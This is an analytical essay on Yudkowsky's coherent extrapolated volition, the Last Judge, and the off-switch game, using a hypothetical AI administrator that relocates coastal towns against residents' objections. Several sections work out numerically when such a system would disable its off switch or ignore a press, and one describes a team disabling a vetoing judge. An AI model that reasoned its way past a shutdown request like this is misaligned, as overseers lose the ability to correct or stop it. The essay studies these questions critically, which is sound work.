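Between friends, Fred's considered refusal settles the matter. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating one another's values and have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". (Parents and children are a recognised exception.) A machine administrator need not share the urge to meddle, but a protest calls into question whether it extrapolates well, so it can't set the rule aside just because it isn't human.

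Yudkowsky argues against simple obedience with the example of Fred, whose genie tries to explain that his wish is dangerous. Fred tells it to stop the insolent backtalk and follow orders, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing someone this way and shooting him. But the example is not a general reason to ignore people who say "stop", because Fred is ordering the genie to act, while the residents are ordering the administrator to stop. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if half a town has moved and the hospital has closed.

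The advice to "listen carefully for 'no'" is mainly about warnings from extrapolated selves. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop them destroying existing cheesecakes. So an objection from our extrapolated selves can override what living people want. The rule does count against the administrator's plan for another reason. Relocating whole towns is a very specific positive act, and Yudkowsky wants much more predictability and agreement for such acts than for a warning.

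Yudkowsky writes, "If we scream, the rules change", and adds that if people will predictably scream later, the rules change now. These lines end a passage about an escape hatch built into extrapolation, so they are not a promise to anyone who protests. If people's extrapolated volitions don't want to be acted on, the system replaces itself or shuts down. A living person's decisions today count for something in her extrapolated volition, but her future self's predicted horror can outweigh them. Direct votes would take over only once people's decisions had caught up with their volitions. A scream therefore reaches the system through the extrapolation procedure, and a faulty procedure may also misread the scream.

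The rule that a young AI should suspend itself when extrapolation becomes chaotic has a similar limit. Spread and muddle trigger the rule, but the AI itself measures them. An administrator with a clear, confident but false picture of the residents would find very little of either, and so would probably not trigger the rule.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's Last Judge would have the clearest power to stop the system. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded to look at the extrapolated outcome before launch and answer only yes or no.

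Arbital illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build a CEV. If they look at the result, the lack of glorious deaths in battle may horrify them, and they will want to override it. If they refuse on principle to look, a mistake in their design may go unnoticed and turn their world into paperclips. As a compromise, a volunteer judge looks at the result and answers only yes or no. Arbital suggests that the judge could sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else.

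The single bit matters because programmers who could adjust the outcome would be tempted to keep adjusting it until it suited them, which Yudkowsky counts as taking over the world. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he writes. But anyone who can say no repeatedly can also steer. Programmers who may reject two procedures and accept a third are in effect choosing among three futures, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Yudkowsky would allow that much. Sixteen tries would give them 4 bits, and he thinks anyone who needs that many tries should rethink the whole strategy. Arbital adds that after a dozen attempts, the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

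The judge could also be wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the extrapolated majority might decide that nobody may affect anyone else without consent, so infants go their own way and never grow into anything their parents would recognise as human. The judge would see the parents weeping, read the wise moral philosophy that justified this, and have to decide whether to allow the outcome. Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to happen, but he says if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get all ten right.

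A harder problem is that the judge might not understand the prediction. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, argues that people can't inspect a powerful AI's output and determine whether its consequences will be good, and that a sufficiently aware AI can deceive people by choosing what to show them. The Last Judge sees a prediction made by the machine being judged, so a "yes" might mean only that the machine had produced an attractive picture, though a "no" would still be informative.

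### Before and after launch

Many of these passages are consistent if we separate the period before launch from the period after. Before launch, the programmers may stop work for any reason, vote to dissolve the AI or leave the decision to a Last Judge. Yudkowsky says that humanity would then be no worse off than before. At some point, he thinks, someone must make the last decision and set the AI "irrevocably in motion", and from then on the programmers have no special role. Later corrections come through the extrapolation. The distinction between a veto and control also helps reconcile the passages, since a veto lets the programmers refuse to take part without letting them decide what humanity gets.

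This makes the paper fairly consistent, but it doesn't help the residents much. They reach for the switch after the administrator has started, when, on this reading, the only people who could have stopped it have already given their verdict. The timing also limits the evidence behind that verdict, because the Last Judge can react only to a preview. The people moved inland learn what it is like to live there only after the time for objecting has passed.

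The exact wording of the safeguards deserves limited weight, because Yudkowsky called the paper obsolete two days after writing it and said he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005. He moved the rules about coherence and influence, including the advice to listen for "no", out of the essential starting design. He was unsure whether a Last Judge would be necessary, and thought a theory of safe AI would have to settle that. The refusal to guess seems firmer, because he repeats near the end of the paper that nobody should force an AI to give a confident answer when its procedure is inadequate. He also doesn't attach these reservations to his claim that a good future will horrify us.

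### What Yudkowsky wrote later

Arbital, the later restatement, keeps the final yes or no but proposes another way to give it. The AI would first extrapolate the wishes of everyone on Earth, then those of the project's contributors. The second result could approve or reject the first but not amend it. After a rejection, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If that also failed, the AI would shut down safely. The contributors wouldn't have to look at the outcome themselves, but the veto would move from a living judge to an extrapolated one. Thomas Cederborg doesn't oppose giving an extrapolated person an off switch, but he argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023) against relying on one for safety.

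Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) distinguishes two approaches to building a safe AI and warns against blurring them. A CEV-style "Sovereign" has exactly the goals people would have under idealized conditions, so it could safely run without accepting any human attempt to stop it. A corrigible AI's goals don't exactly match what people want, but it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown. The Sovereign has a much stronger licence to ignore objections than anything in the 2004 paper grants, but only if its goal is exactly right. Yudkowsky thought that this was far out of reach for a first attempt, and he considered corrigibility somewhat less hopeless, though still "lethally unworkable".

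In his 2023 note on Arbital, he applies the same doubt to the designers. The note discusses a bargaining scheme that would let 1 per cent of people hold the rest to ransom. He writes that anyone who can't reliably see that flaw "and scream about it, potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

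## Can the system use its own model of the objectors to dismiss them?

A system that discounts an objection should be able to name the mistake behind it, but its diagnosis will usually come from the same model that the objectors dispute. The administrator of the coastal towns thinks that residents stay out of habit and fear of change, and that on reflection they would want to leave. When the residents reach for the switch, it uses this model to conclude that habit and fear are motivating them again. The residents object that the model is wrong about them. If they are right, the diagnosis is wrong too, but the administrator would have reached it anyway.

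The diagnosis therefore adds no evidence of its own. A model that attributes love of the coast to habit will explain a protest by habit whether or not habit is the real cause, so its ability to explain the protest has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The diagnosis may still be true, since people sometimes resist change out of habit, but the administrator needs a reason to believe it that doesn't come from the disputed model.

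### Splitting the bill

David Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* proposes a rule, Independence, against this kind of circular reasoning. When you decide how far someone's disagreement should change your mind, you should judge their reliability without using the reasoning that led you to your own view. Suppose two friends have split restaurant bills in their heads for years, and when their answers differed, a calculator has shown each of them right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. The first can't reasonably argue that her friend must be wrong because the answer is $43. Even philosophers who usually favour keeping your view when others disagree tend to agree that she should now be hardly more confident in $43 than in $45.

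The rule still allows some dismissals. *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (Christensen, 2014) describes a listener at a school music contest who is convinced that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man in the next seat, who is Aksel's father, thinks the opposite. The listener can set his opinion aside because parents tend to overrate their children. That is true whoever played better, and the father would probably accept it as a generalisation.

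Part of the administrator's diagnosis might pass the same test. Residents may well agree that people who love a place tend to trust its sea wall too much, and the administrator could then discount what they say about the wall. It can't discount their love of the harbour in the same way. The dispute is about whether that love would survive reflection, and a resident who thinks it belongs to a good life won't agree that it distorts her judgement.

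Christensen has a similar difficulty with Americans who reject human evolution on religious grounds. He is inclined to treat their religious attachment as a bias like the father's, but they deny that it is one, so he doubts that his rule lets him discount their view on that basis. He thinks he may hold firm anyway, because his version of the rule requires you to change your mind only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the dissenters reliable, and he finds no strong reason of that kind here. Without this limit, you would have to give up most of your beliefs if a man in a foil hat rejected nearly all of them, because you would have nothing neutral left to judge him by.

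The administrator might try to treat the residents like the man in the foil hat, but in their case it has independent reason to respect what they say. Most people know a good deal about what they care about, and the administrator relies on this whenever it models them from what they say and do. A defender can answer that nobody has a record of being right about their idealized wishes, but that weakens the administrator's authority as much as the residents'.

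Perhaps the amount of disagreement could show who is unreliable. Christensen imagines a world in which 99 per cent of almanacs are right 98 per cent of the time, and the other 1 per cent, from a careless publisher, are right only 1 per cent of the time. You have excellent reason to think yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one true-or-false question, your confidence in your answer should fall from 98 per cent to about 60, assuming the books make their errors independently. But if the two also disagree on the next question, the stranger's almanac is probably a bad one, and your confidence in your first answer should rise to about 93 per cent. After seventeen disagreements in a row, you should have hardly any doubt left.

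An administrator might reason this way about residents who constantly contradict it. But the argument works only because you know from another source that your almanac has a good publisher. If you knew nothing special about either book, you would learn that one of them was probably bad but not which, and your confidence in yours would stay at 50 per cent however long the list of disagreements grew. The administrator would need similar outside evidence that its own specification is good.

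The system also faces many objectors at once. Christensen points out that you can suspect one friend of being drunk or joking when you know that you are neither, but you can hardly dismiss a large group this way. The residents could still all share a bias, but so could all the judgements that come from a single model.

### If the reasoning really is sound

The administrator's defenders may find Independence too strict, since it would have the administrator set aside good reasoning merely because someone disputes the conclusion. Thomas Kelly, the philosopher who argued that merely possible dissenters can matter as much as actual ones, presses this objection. In a case that Christensen adapts from him, the evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim. One person reasons well and arrives at 0.2, while another reasons badly and arrives at 0.8. If each trusts the other's judgment as much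 as their own and both move to 0.5, the original evidence no longer seems to affect their answer. Two people who had both reasoned badly, to 0.7 and 0.9, would settle on 0.8, and it is hard to believe that learning of each other's conclusions made this reasonable.

*Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) proposes the total evidence view. Other people's opinions are evidence in the same way as the colour of litmus paper, and you should weigh them together with everything else you know. Kelly's main example is a mathematician who finds a correct proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently declares it unsound. She should become less confident, even though she is right, because she can't be certain that she is the one who reasoned correctly. But her proof is still very strong evidence, and a single colleague's rejection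 doesn't cancel it. As more peers weigh in, their opinions make up more of the total evidence and may eventually outweigh the rest.

On this view, an administrator with a sound extrapolation could keep more of its confidence than Christensen would allow. But only the soundness of the extrapolation justifies that confidence, and an administrator with an unsound extrapolation would also conclude that its confidence was justified.

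Christensen replies that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and isn't meant to repair all of a person's earlier mistakes. The person who reasoned badly to 0.8 still has other reasons to move further. Christensen does think the person who reasoned well should move to about 0.5, because her own opinion can't serve as a check on itself.

To explain why, he imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that makes people bad at algebra without their noticing. He has watched tapes of earlier sessions in which he heatedly defended obvious mistakes. If there is a 50 per cent chance that he has just taken the drug, he should be far less sure of his next answer, although anyone else working on the same problem can ignore whether he took it. The residents' objection similarly gives the administrator a reason to doubt its own reasoning, however clear that reasoning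 seems.

Kelly allows that some disagreements require no one to change their mind, if the evidence permits both views. But when people who respect each other's judgement disagree sharply, he and Christensen would both normally expect some change of view, though they differ over how much.

They also differ over Independence itself, which Kelly, in *Online Papers*, says there is good reason to reject. Bogardus and Brinkerhoff (2015), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, report his counterexample. You would naturally dismiss a Holocaust denier because he is ignorant of many relevant facts. But your own belief rests on those same facts, so Independence seems to forbid dismissing him for that reason. Bogardus and Brinkerhoff suggest that a defender of Independence could appeal to a principle you might have stated before meeting him, that someone who has only part of your evidence needn't affect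 your belief. The administrator could say this about the tide tables and the engineering reports, but not about the residents' own lives, because the residents have fuller evidence about those.

*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers further counterexamples and a repaired version of the rule. In *Formulating Independence* (2020), Christensen acknowledges that a reasonably precise version is tricky to find. Even without one, the administrator can borrow a test from Christensen's earlier work, which is whether you could have given your reasons for dismissing someone before you knew what the dispute would be.

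He applies it to a diner who checks her sum several times on paper and with a calculator, and gets $43 each time. Her friend claims to have been just as careful but gets $45. Two people who checked this carefully would almost never disagree, so something odd has probably happened to one of them. The diner can rule out that she herself is joking or drunk, but she can't be as sure about her friend, so she can reasonably stay fairly confident in her answer. Her reasoning doesn't depend on the answer being $43, and she could have worked it out before the bill arrived. The argument "They are resisting because they have not yet seen that they want to move" fails the test because it assumes the disputed conclusion.

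### "Real" selves

The administrator might deny that it is overriding the residents, rather than defend its right to do so. It could argue that they really want to move, so the people at the switch are only obstructing themselves. Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* traces how this idea develops from a harmless one, that people want to be their own masters. Someone who struggles with her impulses may come to think of herself as two selves, a rational one that ought to rule and an unruly one that ought to obey. Other people then credit the rational self with wishes she may know nothing about. They may even identify it with something larger, such as a church or a state. Anyone who claims to speak for this "real" self can then ignore what she says, or torture her, and claim that this treatment is her freedom.

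Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, for reasons such as justice or public health. He thought this implies, at most, that they would not resist if they were rational and as wise as the person coercing them. It is a much bigger claim that they have therefore already chosen it, and so nobody is coercing them. He called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what someone would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses.

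The definition of CEV meets this standard because Arbital writes "want*" with an asterisk to distinguish extrapolated wants from what people do want. Yudkowsky's remark that a dissenter is arguing with her own volition comes closer to failing it, because it treats the extrapolated self as already hers.

The difference affects what the administrator has to justify. If the residents have in some sense already agreed, the struggle at the switch is a kind of confusion, and the administrator has nothing to justify. If they merely would agree under certain conditions, the administrator is moving them against their will based on an estimate, and the residents can reasonably ask how good that estimate is. Berlin also warned that anyone who manipulates the definition of a person enough can make freedom mean whatever they wish. The designers of an extrapolation procedure have a similar power, because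 they decide which changes produce a truer version of someone and which produce somebody else.

### The patient's "no"

Psychoanalysts have faced the charge of circularity. Freud's *Constructions in Analysis* (1937) begins with a critic who said that analysts play "Heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients. The critic's complaint was that analysts take an interpretation to be right if the patient accepts it, and also if he rejects it, because they treat the rejection as resistance. The philosopher Karl Popper complained more broadly that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers", meaning observations that would count against it (quoted in Grünbaum, *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation*).

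An analyst who behaved as the critic described would be reasoning like the courts in Spee's witch trials. Freud thought the charge unjust, and his answer avoids that fallacy. He held that a patient's "no" is compatible with the interpretation being correct but doesn't prove it, and that a "yes" proves little either, since a patient may agree in order to keep something else hidden. He looked instead to what came afterwards, such as new memories that fit the interpretation and extended it.

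Freud gives both "yes" and "no" a likelihood ratio close to 1, which is coherent. An administrator that treated protests the same way would have to stop citing the residents' approval as well. It would also have the same weakness as Freud's method. If neither answer counts for much, the analyst has to rely on subtler signs, and the analyst decides what those signs mean. The method improves on the critic's version only if other people can check the signs.

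Adolf Grünbaum, unlike Popper, thought at least some of Freud's claims were testable. His favourite example was Freud's association of paranoia with male homosexuality. Sass (1998) grants that this claim may yield falsifiable predictions, but argues that many of Freud's other claims clearly don't. The administrator's diagnoses are likely to be just as mixed. "They think the sea wall will hold" is easy to check by asking. "They can't face their grief at leaving" is harder to check, because the administrator would have to identify something that people in that state would do but people who simply love their home would not.

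### Steve and Dave

If neither the administrator nor the residents can settle the matter, perhaps a wiser judge could. Thomas Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* considers giving the off switch to an extrapolated person, who knows more and thinks better than any of us, instead of the living person originally proposed. Cederborg argues that there are a vast number of ways to map a human being onto some other mind, and no objectively correct one for an AI to discover. People have to choose the mapping, so the same mistaken assumption can end up in both the AI's goal and its judge.

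In his first example, the designers extrapolate a man named Steve and give the result a veto over the launch of an AI. Their procedure contains an unnoticed error about what kind of thing a human mind is, so it picks out something that is defined by the details of Steve's neurons but is importantly different from him. It then makes that thing extremely intelligent.

The resulting mind sees that the AI's goal rests on a misunderstanding, and this troubles it. But it knows that it didn't start out as a human being, and it feels even more uncomfortable about vetoing something humans have begun, so it lets the launch go ahead. Steve wouldn't have had that scruple, but he doesn't stop the launch because he hasn't noticed the flaw. If he had, he would never have joined the project. The AI doesn't object either, because the flawed definitions define its goal and it has no reason to see them as a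 problem.

As a safeguard, the designers might require that any mind the procedure produces approve of the procedure. Cederborg's second example shows how this can backfire. Dave is a mind who approves of an extrapolation procedure exactly when it produces Dave, so the requirement strongly favours minds like his. Suppose that every reasonable way of extrapolating Steve leads to someone who rejects any procedure that favours minds like Dave. The requirement then rules out all of those versions of Steve, and Dave may end up representing Steve because Steve, on reflection, would have objected to Dave.

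The requirement can also exclude the judges who would have been most useful, because it rules out those who disapprove of the procedure that made them. A judge who could see the flaw in that procedure might recognise the same flaw in the AI's goal and press the switch.

A judge's approval is weaker evidence that an AI's goal is sound if the same mistaken assumptions shaped both the goal and the judge. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the goal has a hidden flaw, and that the judge approves every sound goal but misses one flaw in ten. The judge's approval then lowers the chance of a flaw to about 1 per cent. Now suppose that half of the possible flaws come from assumptions that also shaped the judge, and that the judge misses all of these. After approval, the chance of a flaw is still almost 6 per cent. If every possible flaw were of this kind, the judge would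 approve every goal, and the chance of a flaw would stay at 10 per cent.

Cederborg's examples show that such failures are possible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. The example of a mind with a scruple about interfering in human affairs is rather contrived. The general worry requires much weaker assumptions, since the same people, with the same blind spots, will probably design both the goal and the judge. Cederborg compares an extrapolated judge to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver believes it makes crashes harmless.

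One of his simpler scenarios is uncomfortably similar to the coastal towns case. A sensible team builds an extrapolated judge, and the judge keeps pressing the switch. The team reasonably estimates that the judge is probably malfunctioning and fears that a rival will launch something worse, so it disables the judge and goes ahead. It has explained away a series of refusals by assuming that something is wrong with whoever is refusing.

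### Does it help to ask living people?

Cederborg calls it silly to rely on the approval of people who haven't been extrapolated. Steve approves of the procedure that replaces him with Dave because he doesn't understand what it will do. Cederborg suspects that no living person understands extrapolation well enough to make an informed choice, and that perhaps nobody could. Asking what a better-informed Steve would say doesn't help, because answering that requires another extrapolation.

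This is a good reason to give little weight to people's approval of a procedure, but it doesn't apply equally to their objections to the results. A resident can notice that the neighbours who moved inland are miserable without knowing anything about how the administrator idealized them. She may be wrong about why they are miserable or how long it will last. But her mistakes come from her own life and circumstances, whereas an extrapolated judge may repeat its designers' mistakes. She can therefore provide a check on those mistakes that the judge can't, even if she knows much less.

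The check may come too late, however, since it works only once the administrator has already moved somebody.

### What would break the circle?

The administrator can dismiss an objection without circular reasoning if it tests its diagnosis in a way the residents would accept as fair. It could start by leaving a detailed forecast with someone the residents trust. Suppose it predicts that 70 per cent of objectors will name the safety of the sea wall as their main reason, and that 80 per cent of those will withdraw their objection after an engineer takes them through the inspection report. If the rival account is right and people stay for the harbour and the graves, 20 per cent should name the wall, and only 20 per cent of those should then withdraw.

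The residents then pick an objector at random. The probability that she names the wall and withdraws her objection is 0.56 on the administrator's account and 0.04 on the rival one, so this result would favour the administrator's account by 14 to 1. If she gives some other reason, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, which favours the rival account by almost 3 to 1. The administrator therefore takes a real risk of being wrong, which it wouldn't if it predicted only that people would be upset. The test compares only these two accounts, and both might be wrong.

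When people drop an objection after hearing an explanation, it matters who gave the explanation. If residents hear from an engineer they chose and then decide to leave, they have reached on their own the conclusion the administrator had attributed to them, and nobody needs to dismiss them. If they heard only from the administrator, they may only have yielded to its skill at persuasion. And if 60 per cent of objectors change their minds, the other 40 per cent may have had a different objection from the beginning, so their continued objection doesn't show that they are slow to understand.

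A good record on other questions could also give the administrator independent grounds for confidence, but only if it was good when the administrator and the residents disagreed. The friends in the restaurant were equals because each had been right half the time *when they disagreed*. Suppose the administrator and the residents have both predicted what would suit the residents on 1,000 earlier occasions. They agreed 940 times and were right every time. On the other 60 occasions, the administrator was right 20 times and the residents 40 times. The administrator was right 96 per cent of the time overall, but wrong in two thirds of the disagreements.

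### Reading an accuracy score

One way to build a track record is to have a language model predict how particular people will answer questions, then ask them those questions. A model that does this using one person's interviews, past answers or messages is often called that person's digital twin. A high score can mean several things, some of them not very impressive.

If 90 per cent of residents say they want to stay, a program that answers "stay" for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time but wrong about everyone who wants to leave. A twin has to beat this baseline before its accuracy is evidence that it can predict individuals' views, and it needs a separate score for people who hold minority views. A model could also correctly predict that 10 per cent of residents want to leave but pick out the wrong households. An administrator could use such a model to plan the number of removal vans,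 but wouldn't be justified in using it to tell a particular family what they wanted.

People are also inconsistent. If residents who answer the same questions two weeks apart repeat only 80 per cent of their answers, a twin that matches 72 per cent of their answers predicts them nine-tenths as well as their own earlier answers do. That ratio may be a fairer measure than the raw 72 per cent. But it can also make a model look better on questions where people are confused, and Yudkowsky would want the system to be especially cautious on those questions.

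Predicting people's views after deliberation would be closer to the administrator's real task. To test this, organisers could randomly assign half of a group of residents to spend several days questioning engineers, fishermen and families who had already moved, while the others carried on as usual. The twins would have to predict everybody's answers beforehand. Many people wouldn't change their minds, so the right baseline would be a model that predicted no change. The twins would show skill if they could identify who would change their minds and in which direction. Even then, the test would cover only a fairly short extrapolation, to what people think after a few days of one kind of discussion.

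An accurate prediction of what people say now reveals even less about their idealized wishes. Even a perfect score on present answers tests only the first of Yudkowsky's two steps, predicting that the woman will drink the bleach, and not the second, changing her beliefs. Two administrators could share a perfect digital twin of every resident. One could ask what the twins would want after a clear explanation of the sea wall's condition, and conclude that the residents would stay and strengthen it. The other could ask what they would want after the thousand hours of drowning footage, and conclude that they would flee inland. Both would predict every answer the residents give today, so no score on those answers could show which had found what the residents would want on reflection.

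## What follows if pressing the off switch is treated as evidence?

A system that treats a press of its off switch as evidence has a reason to leave the switch working, as long as it is unsure of its plan and thinks people are fairly good judges of when to press. If it comes to think they are poor judges, the same reasoning gives it a motive to disable the switch. The off-switch game, a small formal model, formalizes both cases. In the model, the system discounts a press according to its estimate of how often people press the switch by mistake.

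### The robot's three options

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a particular human. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, which may be positive or negative. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass her, perhaps by disabling its off switch, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or presses the switch, for a payoff of 0.

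Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead with an action worth U, and let E stand for expected value. Waiting is worth E[π(U) × U]. If the robot doesn't ask, the best it can do is act when E[U] is positive and switch itself off when it isn't. Its incentive to leave the switch working is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that she allows every good action and stops every bad one. In that case, Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that would otherwise have acted avoids the losses from bad actions she stops, and one that would otherwise have switched itself off gains the benefits of good actions she allows.

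This is true even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good, but the incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Corollary 1 covers a robot with no doubt, for which waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. The robot expects to learn nothing from her, so any chance that she will make a mistake only lowers the expected value of waiting.

### People and lightning

Theorem 1 closely resembles I. J. Good's result that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. A rational human's choice reveals whether U is positive or negative, and the robot gets this information before it acts.

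Lightning can also switch a robot off, but it is equally likely to do so whether the robot's plan is good or bad, so in the terms used for the coastal towns it has a likelihood ratio of 1. If a storm has a 40 per cent chance of cutting the power, waiting to see whether it does before acting is worth only 60 per cent of E[U]. A robot that expects its action to do good would do better to fit a lightning rod. A system that gives human objections a ratio of 1 has the same reason to stop people from switching it off.

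### The toddler in the car

Real people are somewhere between a perfect judge and a thunderstorm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car knows quite well what it is supposed to do, and a toddler would struggle to recognise a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly. (The problem is the child's limited reasoning, so the argument doesn't carry over to an adult with a physical disability.)

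To study cases in between, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is close to zero she is a perfect judge, and when it is enormous she might as well toss a coin. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 gives

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

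A correction is any case where she overrides what the robot would have done on its own. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. The other term is what it gains because her choices follow U, and this gain is larger when the robot is more uncertain. Here π′(U) measures how quickly she becomes more willing to allow the action as it gets better. The toddler's choices hardly follow U and the car has little uncertainty about its task, so Δ is negative for the car.

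Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In the paper's simulations, robots did the most good when they were exactly as uncertain as their evidence warranted.

### Are the residents like the toddler?

For a system that acts on extrapolated volition, U measures how well an action fits what people would want on reflection. Suppose the residents of the coastal towns would welcome the move on reflection, but press the switch because they love the harbour. In the game, that press is the same kind of mistake as the toddler's. The model has no separate category for someone who understands the plan and refuses it, so π represents the whole gap between people's actual and idealized wishes as human error.

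The noisily rational model gives only limited support to this kind of discounting, because π(U) is above one half whenever U is positive, whatever the value of β. People in the model therefore let a good plan through more often than not. The model can't describe Yudkowsky's visitor from 1800, who would reliably veto a good future. An administrator that expects residents to resist a correct plan 75 per cent of the time is assuming that they are systematically wrong, and it can't justify that figure by pointing out that everyone makes occasional mistakes.

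### The coastal towns in numbers

Suppose the move is worth +10 if the administrator is right about what the residents would want, −30 if it is wrong, and 0 if people halt it. The administrator is 90 per cent sure that it is right. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6

If the residents were perfect judges, they would allow the plan whenever it was good and stop it whenever it was bad, so deferring to them would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The administrator should then leave the off switch working, even though it is fairly confident that the plan is good.

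Now suppose that residents fail to stop a bad plan 20 per cent of the time, and that they stop a good plan with probability f. Deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − f) × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 30 = 8.4 − 9f

When f is more than about 27 per cent, this falls below 6, and an administrator that maximises expected value will bypass the residents.

The same threshold determines whether the administrator leaves the switch working and whether it respects a press. Acting at once and deferring to the residents lead to the same result if the residents wouldn't have pressed the switch, so the choice matters only if they would have. The administrator should therefore bypass the residents in advance exactly when it would want to carry on after hearing their objection.

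| Chance that people stop a good plan | Value of deferring (acting at once is worth 6) | Confidence in the plan after a press | Value of carrying on after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.95 | 36% | −15.6 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 69% | −2.3 |
| 26.7% | 6 | 75% | 0 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 82% | 2.7 |
| 75% | 1.65 | 89% | 5.8 |

With these payoffs, carrying on is worthwhile only if the administrator remains more than 75 per cent sure of its plan. A press has to be three times as likely under a bad plan as under a good one to lower the administrator's confidence from 90 per cent to 75. On this reasoning, an administrator whose confidence drops to 36 per cent should stop, while one whose confidence drops only to 89 per cent should carry on without pausing.

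The result is sensitive to f, which the two sides disagree about. Suppose that on the residents' account they would resist a good plan 5 per cent of the time, and on the administrator's account they would do so 75 per cent of the time. If the administrator thinks the two accounts are equally likely to be correct, its overall figure is 40 per cent and it bypasses the residents. It would have to be about 69 per cent sure that the residents' account was correct before it left the switch alone.

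The threshold also depends on how confident the administrator was initially and how much halting would lose. At 99 per cent confidence, it would bypass people even if they stopped a good plan only 2.5 per cent of the time. If half a town has already moved and stopping now would mean a loss of 5 points, the administrator should carry on after a press whenever it is more than 62.5 per cent sure, and the threshold for f falls to about 15 per cent.

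### Listening without obeying

The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) finds the same weakness in a more everyday case in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her real preference.

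But Alice might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. At any error rate above zero, Rob would stop asking if he were confident enough.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because deferring is different from learning. Deferring means Rob has to do what Alice says, whereas listening lets it hear her answer and then do whatever it now thinks best, which never makes it worse off in expectation. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would be willing to listen to Alice but would book the hotel whatever she said. Likewise, an administrator in the bottom row of the table could read every petition with an open mind and still know in advance that it wouldn't stop if someone pressed the off switch.

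Neth's larger complaint is that the robot's starting probabilities, or prior, may be as hard to get right as its reward function, the formula for what it should pursue. The off-switch game was attractive because nobody knows how to write a formula that captures everything people want, and a robot that was uncertain about the formula would supposedly defer anyway. But once people's signals can mislead, whether it defers depends on its prior. Neth also doubts that real AI systems will always value information, since an agent that gives special weight to worst cases, or isn't certain that it will update correctly, may sometimes prefer not to know.

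Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He compares an AI to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when asked. An AI that wants to keep running may likewise change its mind when somebody asks it to shut down, because the request is a credible sign that carrying on could be catastrophic. Thorstad argues that anyone who rejects this conclusion would have to show that AIs will be badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it.

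The coastal administrator is a difficult case for this argument. It cares only about what the residents would want on reflection, so it isn't indifferent to them, and it has heard their request clearly. It carries on because it expected them to object even to a good plan. It may well be confused about them, but nothing in its own calculation would reveal that.

Thorstad's argument works better for existential catastrophes, his main subject. If a wrong plan would lose 120 points instead of 30, the administrator should stop after a press even if it thinks the residents would object to every good plan. A large enough loss outweighs any amount of discounting, provided the system gives that loss a realistic probability.

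Thorstad also points out that an AI might care about respecting a request for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this when they suggest adding a penalty for disabling the switch. In the bottom row of the table, a system that counted overriding people as a harm of 6 points would stop because of the refusal itself, since the press barely changes its estimate of the plan's value.

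### Other beliefs, other mistakes

Theorem 2 relies on a bell-shaped belief, and the noisily rational human makes only one kind of mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes both restrictions. It models an irrational human as a rational player whose goals are reversed with some probability, in which case she picks the worse of her two options. The robot's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and how often the human chooses correctly in each case.

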